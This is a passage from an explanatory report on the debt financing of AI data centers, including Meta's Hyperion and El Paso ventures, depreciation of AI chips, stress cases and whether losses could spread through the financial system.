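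The expansion could also affect Beignet's lenders, because Meta will have both leased buildings and its own at Hyperion. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that hyperscalers may respond to weak demand by moving work out of leased buildings and into their own.

### The El Paso copy

Meta (2026) announced a second venture on 28 July, this time with BlackRock, for a campus in El Paso, Texas. It had prepared for such a deal by March, when its accounts listed $1.48 billion of data center assets that it planned to contribute to a co-development project. Stanciuc's (2026) *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre* calls Hyperion the template, and the terms support that. The El Paso figures come mainly from VermögensZentrum's *Meta, BlackRock partners on USD14 billion Texas data center*.

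| | Hyperion, October 2025 | El Paso, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Blue Owl funds 80%, Meta 20% | BlackRock funds 80%, Meta 20% |
| Capacity in the venture | 2.06 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt |
| Development cost | About $27 billion | About $14 billion |
| Debt | $27.3 billion | About $12.5 billion |
| Partner's initial cash | About $7 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Payment to Meta | About $3 billion | $1 billion |
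| Leases | Four years, renewable for up to 20 | Four years, renewable for up to 20 |
| Guaranteed value at the start | About $28 billion | $13 billion |
| Bonds mature | 2049 | 2048 |

The law firm Milbank (2026) puts the final El Paso debt slightly higher, at $12.6 billion. In both deals, the guaranteed value starts just above the amount borrowed, and the partner borrowed more than its 80 percent share of the development cost.

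Investors were less eager the second time. 金融界's *140亿美元落地得州数据中心园区！Meta(META.US)拉上资管巨头贝莱德(BLK.US)，再掀AI基建军备赛* (2026) reports that BlackRock received about $20 billion of orders, 1.6 times the amount on offer. Borrowers usually hope for orders of several times the amount on offer. The bonds paid 2.875 percentage points more than Treasury bonds. Issuers of investment-grade bonds normally lower that spread during the sale, but BlackRock could not. The price rose somewhat when trading began.

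Meta's own 30-year bonds had a spread of roughly 1.3 points in April and 2.2 points in November. The El Paso structure, though familiar by then, therefore probably cost 0.7 to 1.6 points more than borrowing directly. The comparison is inexact because the bonds differ in length. Hyperion's bonds were trading at a lower spread than the El Paso bonds, so the weak demand may have been due more to the supply of AI debt in July than to distrust of Meta's guarantee.

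IFR had doubted that Hyperion could serve as a template, because another company's auditor might reach a different conclusion on such a close question. Meta found another partner and another group of lenders for El Paso, but IFR's doubt remains until a different company uses the same structure and a different auditor approves it.

### Borrowing against Meta's name without Meta's guarantee

Other companies building capacity for Meta have not always been able to borrow on easy terms. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reports that CleanSpark had to offer investors large concessions in September to finance a data center it is developing for Meta. The article presents this as a sign that bond markets were becoming difficult for borrowers with lower ratings.

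CoreWeave borrows against its chips and customer contracts. In November it was preparing a loan of about $4.5 billion, reportedly backed by chips and a Meta contract, with a yield of 7 to 7.5 percent. It expected loans of this kind to cover more than 90 percent of the spending they finance. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *CoreWeave* that, under the company's published contracts, customers' duty to pay depends on CoreWeave delivering the capacity. Lenders who price such a loan on Meta's credit therefore also take the risk that CoreWeave delivers late or not at all.

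## How a project could lose money and who would bear the loss

In the September version of his paper, Van Nieuwerburgh lists four dangers for data center investors: dependence on a few tenants, technology that ages quickly, delays, and uncertainty about what buildings and equipment will be worth later. A project can often survive one of these. If a tenant leaves a building that other companies want, the owner finds another. If a building loses value while its tenant keeps paying, the lenders still get their money. Losses would be largest if several of these problems happened at once, and weak demand for AI could cause most of them.

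### Dependence on one tenant

A large AI data center often has a single tenant, so it can lose all its income if that tenant leaves. In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh adds that hyperscalers, which own some data centers and rent others, may move work out of the rented buildings and into their own if they need less computing. They have already paid for their own buildings and can stop paying rent on the others when the leases end.

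A modest fall in a hyperscaler's demand for computing can severely reduce its landlords' business. Suppose a hyperscaler uses 10 gigawatts of capacity, of which it owns 6 and rents 4. If its needs fall by a fifth and it makes the whole cut in rented buildings, its landlords lose half of their business with it.

Van Nieuwerburgh gives no example of a hyperscaler doing this, and some contracts would make it slow or expensive. Clifford Chance (2026) describes a group of deals in which the bond's rating follows the tenant's. In these deals, an investment-grade hyperscaler leases the whole campus, starts paying rent on a fixed date, and backs the rent with a guarantee. The firm's two examples are Hyperion and a campus in Michigan that Oracle leases.

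The Michigan lenders have simpler protection than Hyperion's. The rating agency KBRA (2026) rated the project's $14 billion of notes BBB in May, partly because repayment does not rely on Oracle renewing its leases. Meta can leave Hyperion every four years, though it may then have to pay on its guarantee.

Even a firm lease protects the Michigan lenders only if Oracle can pay the rent. KBRA warned that it could downgrade the notes if Oracle's credit weakened. By August, S&P had cut Oracle to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, partly because Oracle relies on a small number of customers, according to the trade publication Capacity. One of them is OpenAI, which still loses money and has a contract with Oracle worth about $300 billion.

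Neoclouds are riskier tenants. CRE Daily's *Neocloud Tenants Spark Data Center Financing Concerns* reports that some sign 15-year leases while their own customers commit for a few hours to several years. Lenders have responded by asking for investment-grade guarantees, collateral in advance or a claim on the chips. According to *Data center financing* (2026), an interview in PREA Quarterly, a magazine for institutional property investors, CoreWeave earned more than 70 percent of its revenue from Microsoft and Nvidia and had $56 billion of lease commitments running for about a decade.

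In his March slides, Van Nieuwerburgh sums up the optimists' reply as "compute is compute", meaning that if one tenant disappeared, many others would want the space and the chips. This is convincing when a single company fails for its own reasons and data centers are nearly full, but much less so if the tenant leaves because the whole industry needs less computing.

### Late power, buildings and hardware

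An unfinished data center earns nothing while interest on its debt builds up. The building and power supply for Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus cost $2.6 billion. If lenders provided 75 percent of that at 7 percent interest, a one-year delay would add almost $140 million in interest, or about a fifth of the $650 million the owners put in.

Projects could be delayed for many reasons. In his slides, Van Nieuwerburgh puts the average wait for a grid connection at four years. He also points to the small number of companies that make advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machines, including TSMC in Taiwan, where a political crisis could interrupt production.

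In the strongest deals, the tenant bears most of the construction risk. According to *Study*, a blog post about the Hyperion deal by the investor findvalue23, Meta must start paying full rent in June 2029 even if the campus is late, and recovers the money gradually through credits. Meta also pays any construction costs above 105 percent of the budget. Van Nieuwerburgh states in his slides that Meta bears all the construction risk. If the post is right, that is slightly too strong, because the venture would bear the first $1.35 billion of overruns on a $27 billion budget.

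Oracle's rent in Michigan also starts on fixed dates, and Oracle cannot cancel its leases if a building is late. The four buildings should be substantially complete between December 2026 and January 2028, well before the leases require. The developers have set aside about 12.4 percent of the project budget for unexpected costs. KBRA estimates that replacing the main contractor would cost 7 to 13 percent of the maximum construction price, which the reserve could probably cover, but perhaps with little left for anything else.

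Lenders have less protection when a customer's payment depends on delivery, as it does in CoreWeave's published contracts. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that lenders who rely on lease income could face shortfalls if suppliers cannot deliver enough hardware. The warning applies more to contracts like CoreWeave's than to Hyperion, where Meta would presumably owe rent even on a data hall without chips.

Van Nieuwerburgh also acknowledges that a shortage could help the owners of finished data centers by limiting their competition. A general delay would therefore hurt investors in unfinished projects but might benefit those in completed ones.

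### Buildings that age faster than their debt

The Hyperion bonds mature in 2049, and nobody knows what kind of building AI will need by then. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's slides, the next generation of AI racks will use 130 to more than 250 kilowatts each. Racks that dense may need new cooling and electrical systems, as current racks already do in many older data centers.

The lease determines who pays for a refit. Oracle has a "triple-net" lease in Michigan, under which the tenant runs and maintains the building at its own expense. In a "turnkey" data center, the landlord provides working power and cooling and, according to the slides, usually pays for technical upgrades. But a triple-net lease protects the landlord only until it ends, after which a building that needs expensive work will rent for less.

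A data center could also lose money because of its location. Companies can train models far from their users, but inference, or running a finished model, often has to be done closer to them. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that companies may build too many centers for training and too few for inference, and that a remote campus may be hard to convert from one to the other. He also mentions quantum computing and AI that runs on phones or in cars, but he offers no evidence that either is taking work from large data centers, so denser racks and poor locations seem to be more immediate risks.

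The main counterargument is that a site's power connection may be worth more than its building. As long as new connections take years, a company might refit an old data hall that already has one. This protects the site's value only while power is scarce, and Van Nieuwerburgh lists abundant power among the changes that could disrupt the market.

### How long AI chips stay useful

Most companies expect to replace AI chips several times during a building's life, but estimates differ on whether a chip lasts closer to three years or six. Advait Arun, who studies infrastructure finance at the Center for Public Enterprise, told PREA Quarterly that a GPU's useful life might be about three years, though he stressed that nobody had confirmed a figure. He said hyperscalers were moving to depreciating them over about five or six years. Van Nieuwerburgh gives a range of four to six years and notes in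 his slides that the longer depreciation schedules raise reported earnings.

Accountants depreciate equipment by spreading its cost over the years a company expects to use it. The table divides the $5.6 billion cost of the equipment in Van Nieuwerburgh's campus into equal annual charges for each of three possible lifespans.

| Assumed life | Yearly charge against profit | Value in the accounts after three years |
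|---|---|---|
| Six years | $0.93 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Five years | $1.12 billion | $2.24 billion |
| Three years | $1.87 billion | None |

If a company assumed its chips would last six years and they lasted three, it would overstate its yearly profit by $0.93 billion and then have to write off $2.8 billion. This assumption does not change the company's cash, since the company has already paid for the chips, but it can mislead investors who judge the company by its profits.

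The two sides are partly talking about different things. Arun is concerned that chips may wear out and that the new ones Nvidia and AMD release every year push down the resale price of old ones. A company competing to train the best model may replace a chip that another company would use for easier work. The chip is still useful, but its owner may not earn enough from it to repay a loan.

Rental prices are a better guide to a chip's working life than accounting schedules, because an old chip is worth running as long as its rent exceeds its running costs. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a $4 million rack and its cooling would use about $120,000 of electricity a year, or 3 percent of the purchase price, so the rent could fall a long way before switching the rack off would save money. But if the building has no spare power, the old rack also uses power that a new one could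 use more profitably. Scarce power can therefore shorten the chips' working life while keeping the building valuable.

Recent demand supports the longer estimates of how long chips stay useful. Anthropic bought computing capacity at short notice and high prices in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests a shortage that gives owners a reason to keep older chips running. But this is weak evidence about 2029 or 2030, when there will be several newer generations of chips and possibly far more capacity.

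Lenders have mostly chosen loan lengths between the two estimates. Chip and equipment loans backed by the borrower itself run for about 4.5 to 4.75 years, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (2026). One such loan to CoreWeave covers 70 percent of the cost of the GPUs.

On those terms, a lender would provide $2.8 million for a $4 million rack. If the borrower repaid it evenly over 4.75 years, it would still owe about $1 million after three years. A rack that lost value evenly over six years would then be worth $2 million, about twice the debt. If the rack instead lost all its value evenly over three years, the debt would exceed the rack's value after about 19 months, and the lender would have to rely on the borrower's other income.

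Interest rates suggest that lenders give more weight to the borrower and its customers than to the equipment. Cape Fear Advisors reports a rate of 7 percent on CoreWeave debt backed by a Meta contract and 8.28 percent on a lease backed by SpaceX's credit. Fermi, a developer whose main project still relied on a non-binding letter of intent, paid 12.3 to 16.9 percent on loans against turbines and other equipment. Turbines last much longer than chips, so fast-aging equipment cannot be the main reason for Fermi's higher rates.

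### What an empty data center would sell for

If the tenant leaves and nobody replaces it, the lenders can rely only on a sale of the data center and any guarantee. IFR reports that S&P added nothing to Meta's debt for the Hyperion guarantee, because it expected the campus to be worth more than the guaranteed sum.

Yet S&P's analysts also considered the Hyperion deal itself fairly risky, according to The Information, and listed the guarantee among the features that made it safer. These views are compatible, since a guarantee can protect lenders in a bad year even if the guarantor will probably never pay. But the guarantee improved the bonds' rating, and S&P did not count it as part of Meta's debt. An investor who relied on both judgments could underestimate what Meta would owe in a slump.

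Hyperion's size could make a sale difficult because few companies could take over the whole campus. Its planned capacity is 2.06 gigawatts, and 11 of the 20 large data center owners in Van Nieuwerburgh's slides each have less than that in their entire portfolios. However, Meta can give up individual buildings, and several smaller tenants might be easier to find than one large one.

Past sale prices are weak evidence of what an empty data center campus would sell for in a slump, because they come from a boom in which buyers could borrow two-thirds of the cost. S&P Global counted about $450 billion of data center transactions over five years, financed with more than $300 billion of debt. It warned that competition among investors could lead to excessive borrowing and unsustainable prices, though it expected the damage to vary between owners if AI revenue disappointed.

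### A stress case

Consider a project with the round numbers Van Nieuwerburgh uses for Hyperion: assets of $30 billion, debt of $27 billion and equity of $3 billion. The assets can lose 10 percent of their value before the equity is gone. More generally, the largest loss of value that the owners can absorb is:

1 − debt ÷ asset value

The debt service coverage ratio, which is income divided by the interest and principal due, shows separately how far income can fall before the project can't cover its debt payments. Hyperion's reported ratio is about 1.15, so its income could fall by 1 − 1 ÷ 1.15, or about 13 percent. If the project owed $2.5 billion a year, it would earn $2.875 billion and could lose $375 million of that and still cover its payments.

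The 1.15 ratio is plausible but not certain. Meta's rent under the first leases is about 1.2 times the yearly bond payments, assuming those payments are equal. If Beignet receives only its 80 percent share of the rent, the ratio is about 1. The Michigan project is a firmer comparison because KBRA published its average ratio, which is 1.14.

The first test is about the price of the assets and the second is about the money coming in, so a project can fail one and pass the other.

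| Event | Owners' equity | Payments to lenders |
|---|---|---|
| The campus loses 30% of its value, but the tenant keeps paying | Gone, at current prices | Made in full |
| Repairs cut one year's income by 20%, but the value is unchanged | Still there | About $200 million short that year, unless reserves cover it |
| A new tenant pays 20% less for the long term | Probably gone | About $200 million short every year |

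The article warns that a 10 percent fall in cash flow could wipe out the equity, but this confuses whether the project is worth more than its debt with whether it can make its payments. The equity could be wiped out if buyers expect the fall to last, since they would then pay about 10 percent less for the project. The project could still make all its payments in that case.

The 13 percent margin is also less useful here than it would be for a hotel, where income varies with the number of guests. The owner of a data center with one tenant and a fixed rent normally receives the full rent until the lease ends, but may receive much less or nothing after that.

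Suppose the tenant leaves and the campus sells for $18 billion, 40 percent less than its original value. The project still owes $27 billion, and the tenant has guaranteed that sum. The $12 billion loss is divided as follows.

| Who bears the loss | Guarantee paid in full | Guarantor can pay only half | No guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity investors | $3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Guarantor | $9 billion | $4.5 billion | – |
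| Lenders | None | $4.5 billion | $9 billion |
| Lenders' loss as a share of the debt | 0% | 17% | 33% |

Meta could afford the $9 billion, which is less than a third of its operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. A slump deep enough to empty Hyperion would probably also affect Meta's other guarantees and leases. But lenders would lose money only if the bills exceeded what Meta could pay or if a condition in the contract released Meta from paying.

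Meta is both the tenant and the guarantor at Hyperion. If it went bankrupt, the lenders could lose the rent and the guarantee together, just when they needed to sell a very large empty campus. For Michigan's lenders, the equivalent danger is an Oracle bankruptcy, which is more likely than a Meta bankruptcy, judging by Oracle's credit rating.

### When the debt has to be refinanced

A fall in value can hurt a project that has never missed a payment if its loan comes due and new lenders will not lend enough to repay it. After five years, Millbrook's landlord in the earlier example owes $31 million on a hall that cost $40 million. If the hall is now worth $32 million and new lenders will provide 75 percent of that, the landlord can borrow only $24 million. It must find the other $7 million or default. That shortfall is larger than the $4 million of equity it originally invested.

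Arun warned about this in *Bubble or Nothing* (November 2025). Data center leases often last 10 to 15 years and the loans 15 to 30, while the chips need replacing much sooner. He feared that the various refinancing deadlines could set off a "Minsky moment" (named for the economist Hyman Minsky), a sudden collapse after borrowers have come to depend on new loans to repay old ones.

By the summer of 2026, Arun was less worried about the largest companies. PREA Quarterly summarized his view by writing that the "maturity wall" had receded. His own wording was more cautious, that perhaps the Minsky moment was "submerged or delayed". He gave two reasons:

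- In at least one planned deal, lenders had replaced the usual series of loans with a single loan covering construction and the life of the data center. The hyperscaler had agreed to pay for cost overruns and to start paying rent even if the power connection was late.
- The Hyperion bonds do not need refinancing before 2049, and investors were treating them as almost as safe as government debt. In February 2026 they traded at 107 percent of face value.

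In October, Van Nieuwerburgh similarly said on the Brookings podcast, according to 许, that most data center deals, like Hyperion, use long-term debt to pay for long-lived assets, and that this limits the danger.

That is reasonable for the buildings at Hyperion and in Michigan, but not for chip loans or construction loans. Chip loans last less than five years and need refinancing unless the borrower fully repays them in that time. Construction loans usually need replacing too. Because so many projects began during the same boom, their loans may fall due close together, so a single bad year could affect many of them.

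Refinancing is also most likely to fail when projects most need it. Chicago Booth (2026) explains that if investors begin to doubt AI companies' long-term commitments, valuations fall and borrowers can raise less against them. A landlord could then face a lower property value, a cautious lender and a financially weaker tenant in the same year.

Arun's revised view is that only the largest buyers of computing have enough cash to be safe. He said smaller companies were more fragile than they looked. For example, he said CoreWeave was taking on new debt to repay old debt and was close to having to borrow to pay its interest. The more recent CoreWeave loan, at 7 percent, shows that the company can still borrow fairly cheaply against a contract with Meta, though it may not be able to without such a contract.

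## Whether the borrowing threatens the financial system

Data center investors could lose hundreds of billions of dollars without harming anyone who had no stake in AI. The losses become systemic only if they spread until sound borrowers elsewhere in the economy struggle to get credit. For AI debt to do that kind of damage, four things would have to happen:

1. Demand for AI disappoints across the industry, not just at one company.
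2. Many projects lose income or value at about the same time.
3. The losses reach lenders that have little equity or that must repay their own funders at short notice.
4. Those lenders sell assets or stop lending to businesses and households that have nothing to do with AI.

Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in September that the new financing can make exposures "more layered, correlated, and difficult to observe". Lenders with correlated exposures are more likely to lose money at the same time. When those exposures are hard to observe, regulators may not know which lenders are weak until they are in trouble.

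### How a fall in demand could spread

Brown reports that the AI infrastructure being built would have to bring in $3.7 trillion a year, or roughly 9 percent of GDP, within six years to earn its owners a 10 percent return. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue equivalent to about $108 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. That figure excludes much of the AI revenue of the cloud and advertising businesses, but the gap is still very wide. Missing the target would not by itself cause defaults, because lenders can get their money back from a project that earns its owners far less than 10 percent.

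In the Chicago Booth article, Hepp points to two events in July 2026 that could have weakened demand for paid AI. A Chinese laboratory released a free model that came close to matching the leading American ones, and US lawmakers proposed letting the government shut down the most powerful models. Demand kept growing anyway, at least at Anthropic, whose revenue rose 47 percent that quarter.

If demand fell, some loans would be affected sooner than others. Hepp explains that loans secured by shares can be affected quickly, because the lender checks the debt against the value of the shares. When chips are the collateral, the lender may revalue them and lend less. Project loans usually get into trouble later, when the tenant weakens, the borrower breaks a condition of the loan or the debt comes due.

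Forced sales could spread the losses. If several AI labs defaulted together, their lenders would try to sell many used chips at once, and the price would drop. This would also reduce the value of the collateral held by lenders whose borrowers were still paying.

Many institutions would lose money on several types of investment at once. A speaker in a discussion published by The Capitol Forum described investors with money in private credit, banks, corporate bonds and shares, all of it "pointing towards data centers".

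### The test of data center shares

In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh estimated the beta of data center shares, which is the percentage by which they tend to move when the stock market moves by 1 percent. If the market falls 10 percent, shares with a beta of 0.5 tend to fall 5 percent.

He used monthly returns on listed data center REITs from January 2018 to December 2025. For each 36-month period, he estimated this equation:

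R − T = a + β(M − T) + γ(B − T) + other factors + error

R is the return on the data center shares, M is the return on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, B is the return on ten-year Treasury bonds and T is the return on short-term Treasury bills. The bond term separates the effect of interest rates from that of the stock market. The other four factors are standard and capture differences in company size, valuation, profitability and investment. Van Nieuwerburgh then repeated the estimate, moving the period forward by a month each time. Beta rose from roughly 0.5 in the earlier periods to around 1 in the recent ones.

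Van Nieuwerburgh concludes that data centers no longer behave like defensive infrastructure, which investors buy partly because it holds up when shares fall. The result supports this reasonably well. A pension fund that owns technology shares and data center REITs now has less protection than it would have had in 2020.

The result is much less informative about the risk of a financial crisis. Beta measures systematic risk, which an investor cannot remove by holding many different shares. It differs from systemic risk, which is the risk that the financial system as a whole fails. The companies in the S&P 500 have an average beta of 1 by definition, but the average company in the index does not endanger the banks. Beta also does not measure whether tenants will pay their rent or how much lenders would recover if they did not.

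The test also covers a small part of the industry over a short time. Its eight years of data contain only two full, non-overlapping 36-month periods, and the first includes the pandemic, when remote work may have helped data centers while other businesses suffered. Listed companies own only about a quarter of the capacity held by the 20 large owners in Van Nieuwerburgh's slides. The biggest data center REITs, Equinix and Digital Realty, serve thousands of customers, so their shares are an imperfect guide to a campus with one tenant.

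In a second version, Van Nieuwerburgh split the S&P 500 into AI shares and all others. Over the most recent three years, data centers were as exposed to the other shares as to the AI shares. He takes this as a further sign that data centers are a poor hedge against AI risk. But if worries about AI demand were the main reason for the higher beta, data centers should have followed AI shares more closely than the rest. General investor confidence could explain part of the increase in beta. He also based the split on an AI fund's holdings in March 2026, and some of those companies may have had little to do with AI in 2018.

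### Who holds the debt

The highest estimate comes from the Brookings podcast *The $10 trillion question* (2026). Van Nieuwerburgh said that by his preliminary count, borrowers had issued about $1.4 trillion of debt for structures of this kind, and banks held $700 to $800 billion of it.

许's summary uses the $1.4 trillion figure for off-balance-sheet financing in general, with Hyperion as the example, and does not divide it by type of loan. That figure is hard to reconcile with Hepp's count, in which project loans, securitizations, private credit and chip-backed loans add up to about $545 billion. Adding the hyperscalers' ordinary bonds still gives only about $1.07 trillion, and those bonds should not count because they are on the companies' balance sheets. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure for banks alone is about three times Hepp's figure for project and data center loans from all lenders.

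Van Nieuwerburgh's $1.4 trillion figure may include loans that banks have promised but not yet paid out, or projects outside the United States. It may also include bank loans to private credit funds that then lend to data centers, which would count some of the money twice. For now, the figure is best treated as the top of a range.

| Holder | Known or estimated amount | Typical position |
|---|---|---|
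| Banks | $700–800 billion (Van Nieuwerburgh), or probably less than $250 billion of project loans (Hepp) | Usually repaid before other lenders |
| Private credit funds | About $200 billion (Hepp's estimate) | Often exposed to losses before banks |
| Bond funds, insurers and pension funds | Most of the $520 billion of hyperscaler bonds and much of the $60 billion of securitized debt, with no reliable split | Mostly safer debt |
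| Pension funds and endowments, through private credit funds | Part of the $200 billion above | Bear the funds' losses |

Pension funds are exposed in two ways, since they buy bonds directly and also invest in the funds that make riskier loans. Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters in September that the risks were "coming to a pension fund near you, so to speak". That fairly describes who is exposed, but a pension fund can lose money without setting off a crisis because its members cannot all withdraw their pensions at once.

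The uncertainty about banks matters most. Asia Times (2025) quotes long-run historical research that found bubbles do the most damage when credit grows alongside them, and explains that "credit" here means bank loans, not bonds. The AI boom looks more like one of those bubbles if banks hold half of the $1.4 trillion, but most of the riskiest debt is outside the banks if Hepp is right.

### Whether lenders could absorb the losses

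The same loss hurts a bank much more than a private credit fund. Van Nieuwerburgh puts leverage at about 90 percent for banks and 50 percent for the private credit industry. If a bank and a fund each have $100 billion of assets, including $5 billion of data center loans, and those loans lose a fifth of their value, each loses $1 billion. That is 10 percent of the bank's $10 billion of equity and 2 percent of the fund's $50 billion.

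The 5 percent share in this example matches the share the BIS researchers reported for private credit in *Financing the AI boom*, where AI-related companies accounted for about 5 percent of the average fund's loans. But only about a fifth of funds lent to such companies. If the average includes the funds that didn't, those that did had about a quarter of their lending in AI. A loss of a fifth on those loans would cost them 10 percent of their equity, as much as the bank in the example would lose.

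Hepp ran a stress test on the whole financial system. In his severe case, AI-related shares lose $10 to $14 trillion and lenders lose $60 to $140 billion. He describes these figures as an illustration, not a forecast. Private credit funds and specialized AI debt funds would take the first losses and pass them on to pension plans, endowments and private-equity-owned insurers. Banks would usually lose less, because borrowers have to repay them first.

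The result depends on Hepp's lower estimate of the debt. If all his losses fell on the $545 billion of debt other than hyperscaler bonds, lenders would lose 11 to 26 percent of it. At the same rates, losses on $1.4 trillion of debt would be about $150 to $360 billion. If banks bore half, they would lose up to $180 billion, or about 7 percent of the roughly $2.5 trillion of equity in American banks. The banking system could survive that, though a few banks with large data center portfolios might be in serious trouble.

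Lenders can also fail by running out of cash, even if their loans are sound. In the podcast, Klein asked Van Nieuwerburgh about structured investment vehicles, which held long-term mortgage debt before the 2008 crisis. They borrowed for short periods, so they had to keep finding new lenders, and they collapsed when they no longer could. Van Nieuwerburgh agreed there were similarities, but most data center deals, apart from construction and chip loans, do not need new lenders every few years. Investors would also find it fairly hard to start a run on private credit funds, since most funds lock in their money for four to eight years, according to the BIS researchers.

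These protections make a sudden panic less likely but do not prevent losses. Private loans rarely trade, and funds revalue them only occasionally. Hepp therefore expects trouble to appear as a series of failed refinancings, restructurings and delayed projects.

### Whether other borrowers would lose credit

In Chicago Booth Review's *Will Private Credit Spark a Financial Crisis?*, the economist Amir Sufi explains that companies with roughly 10 to 500 employees traditionally borrowed from banks and finance companies but can now also borrow from private credit funds. Funds that lost money on data centers might make fewer loans to these companies.

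Larger borrowers would have alternatives. Econbrowser's *Private Credit, AI, and Financial Stability* puts the market for large loans shared among many lenders at $1.3 trillion at the end of 2023, and the market for bonds from companies with lower credit ratings at $1.6 trillion. A company with 50 employees cannot easily use either market, so it would depend on its bank.

The threat to the financial system is the least certain part of the chain. Private credit funds managed only about $100 billion in 2010, and the industry is now more than twenty times larger, so the 2008 crisis offers little guide to how it would behave. Banks provide credit lines to these funds. A fund at 50 percent leverage would have to lose half its assets before its bank lost money on a fully drawn loan, but a bank worried about losses could reduce the credit line much earlier and force the fund to stop lending.

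### A recession without a banking crisis

A collapse in AI shares and construction could hurt the economy even if every bank survived. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank that focuses on workers, estimated the effect of lower share prices in EPI's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*. He supposed that American shares fell from 40 times company earnings to 30 times. Households own about $40 trillion of shares, so they would lose about $10 trillion. People typically spend about 2 cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose:

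$10 trillion × 0.02 = $200 billion, or about 0.65 percent of GDP

Bivens thinks that would slow an otherwise healthy economy without pushing it into recession. Relative to the size of the economy, the lost wealth would be about half of what Americans lost when the housing bubble burst. Each dollar lost would also reduce spending only a third to a half as much as a dollar of lost housing wealth does.

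Bivens's other reason for calm was that companies were still paying for most investment out of their profits, which he found using data to the end of 2025. That is less reassuring now, because by the autumn of 2026 the five hyperscalers were spending more than their operating cash flow. Bivens had acknowledged that financing was becoming more opaque, and that the financial industry is good at keeping risks out of the kind of data he used.

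A fall in construction would add to the fall in household spending. Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School that "we'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers". Bivens disagreed. He calculated that AI-related investment had added about 0.35 percentage points more than usual to growth in the first half of 2025, and pointed out that much of the equipment came from abroad, which reduces its contribution to American output. Van Nieuwerburgh relied on the last quarter of 2025, in which he found that AI infrastructure accounted for essentially all growth. Neither figure shows what would have happened without AI, since some of the workers and money would have gone to other projects.

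The BIS researchers found that growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after earlier investment booms ended. The slowdown was largest after the dot-com boom. A similar slowdown now would cause defaults on mortgages, car loans and business loans unrelated to AI. These defaults may be more likely to hurt banks than losses on data centers.

### How earlier booms ended for creditors

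Railroad lending led to the kind of crisis that the AI boom's critics fear. In September 1873, the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after it could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway. Other banks failed in the panic that followed, and the New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days. In a second wave of railroad bankruptcies in the 1890s, many bondholders had to accept new securities that paid less interest.

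The telecommunications bust cost creditors a lot but did not bring down the banking system. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 with about $41 billion of debt, and many of its bondholders recovered little more than a third of what they were owed. Equipment makers such as Lucent had lent to their customers and lost some of that money, which is an uncomfortable precedent for Broadcom's guarantees.

Bivens argues that the financial aftermath of 2001 was mild because companies had mostly raised money from shareholders, who lost their investment without passing the losses on. This explanation fits the failed internet retailers better than the telecommunications companies, which had borrowed heavily. But the telecommunications defaults arguably strengthen his broader conclusion, because the banks withstood them too.

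Lenders to the AI boom fund themselves more like those in the telecommunications boom than those in the railroad boom. Bond investors and funds that do not face sudden withdrawals hold much of the debt. The main data center tenants are also financially stronger than the railroads or WorldCom were. Meta could pay its rent from advertising revenue even if its AI products failed, whereas a railroad without enough freight had little other income.

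The assets behind AI borrowing are less durable than the fiber networks of the late 1990s. Hepp notes that those networks became indispensable, although many of the financial structures behind their first owners did not survive. Fiber could sit unused for years until demand caught up. About two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment, which could become obsolete during a similar wait. A later owner would still get the building and its power connection, but a lender with chips as collateral could not count on getting its money back by waiting for demand to recover.

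Creditors may also find few buyers for a failed company's data centers. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like the railroads' could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. If a cash-rich hyperscaler bought a failed competitor's data centers, it would limit the disruption, but it could pay the lenders a low price if there were few other bidders.

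### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026, which partly tested whether such a fall spreads to credit. Data center shares fell on 22 October as investors reconsidered how quickly companies would build and how they would pay, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Stocks Fall as Investors Reassess AI Expansion Timeline* (2026). The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent on 5 November, to about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value in two months, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

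Lenders became more selective but did not stop lending. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reported in October that CoreWeave had about $50 billion of debt and that one of its bonds yielded around 15 percent. Yet in November, CoreWeave was preparing to borrow at 7 to 7.5 percent against chips and a contract with Meta. Investors evidently had much more confidence in Meta's promise to pay than in CoreWeave's.

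A high yield on an existing bond suggests what new borrowing without such support might cost CoreWeave, though it does not raise the interest the company already pays. Refinancing all $50 billion at 15 percent would cost $7.5 billion a year in interest, compared with about $3.6 billion at 7.25 percent. The company would probably have to stop expanding long before it reached that point.

Stronger companies, including Meta and Oracle, could still sell bonds in early November. So far, the situation looks more like the dot-com bust of 2001 than the financial crisis of 2008, with large losses for shareholders and high borrowing costs for the weakest AI companies.

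However, this was a mild test. Those bond sales came just before the worst day for shares, so they don't indicate how lenders reacted to it. Shares also fell mainly because investors' expectations changed, while repayment of project loans depends on tenants paying their rent. Losses on private loans could take months to appear.

Interest rates make the risk from AI borrowing harder to judge, because higher Treasury yields can lower share prices and make refinancing more expensive even when demand for AI is strong. *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, describes yields as approaching levels last seen before the 2008 crisis.

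### How the economists' verdicts compare

*The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (Gomes 2026) makes the strongest criticism of the authorities. Joao Gomes, a finance professor at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the Federal Reserve has invested heavily since 2008 in understanding banks, housing and mortgages, and now needs comparable expertise in private markets. He says it needs to know where leverage is building up, which debts will need refinancing, and who would ultimately bear the losses.

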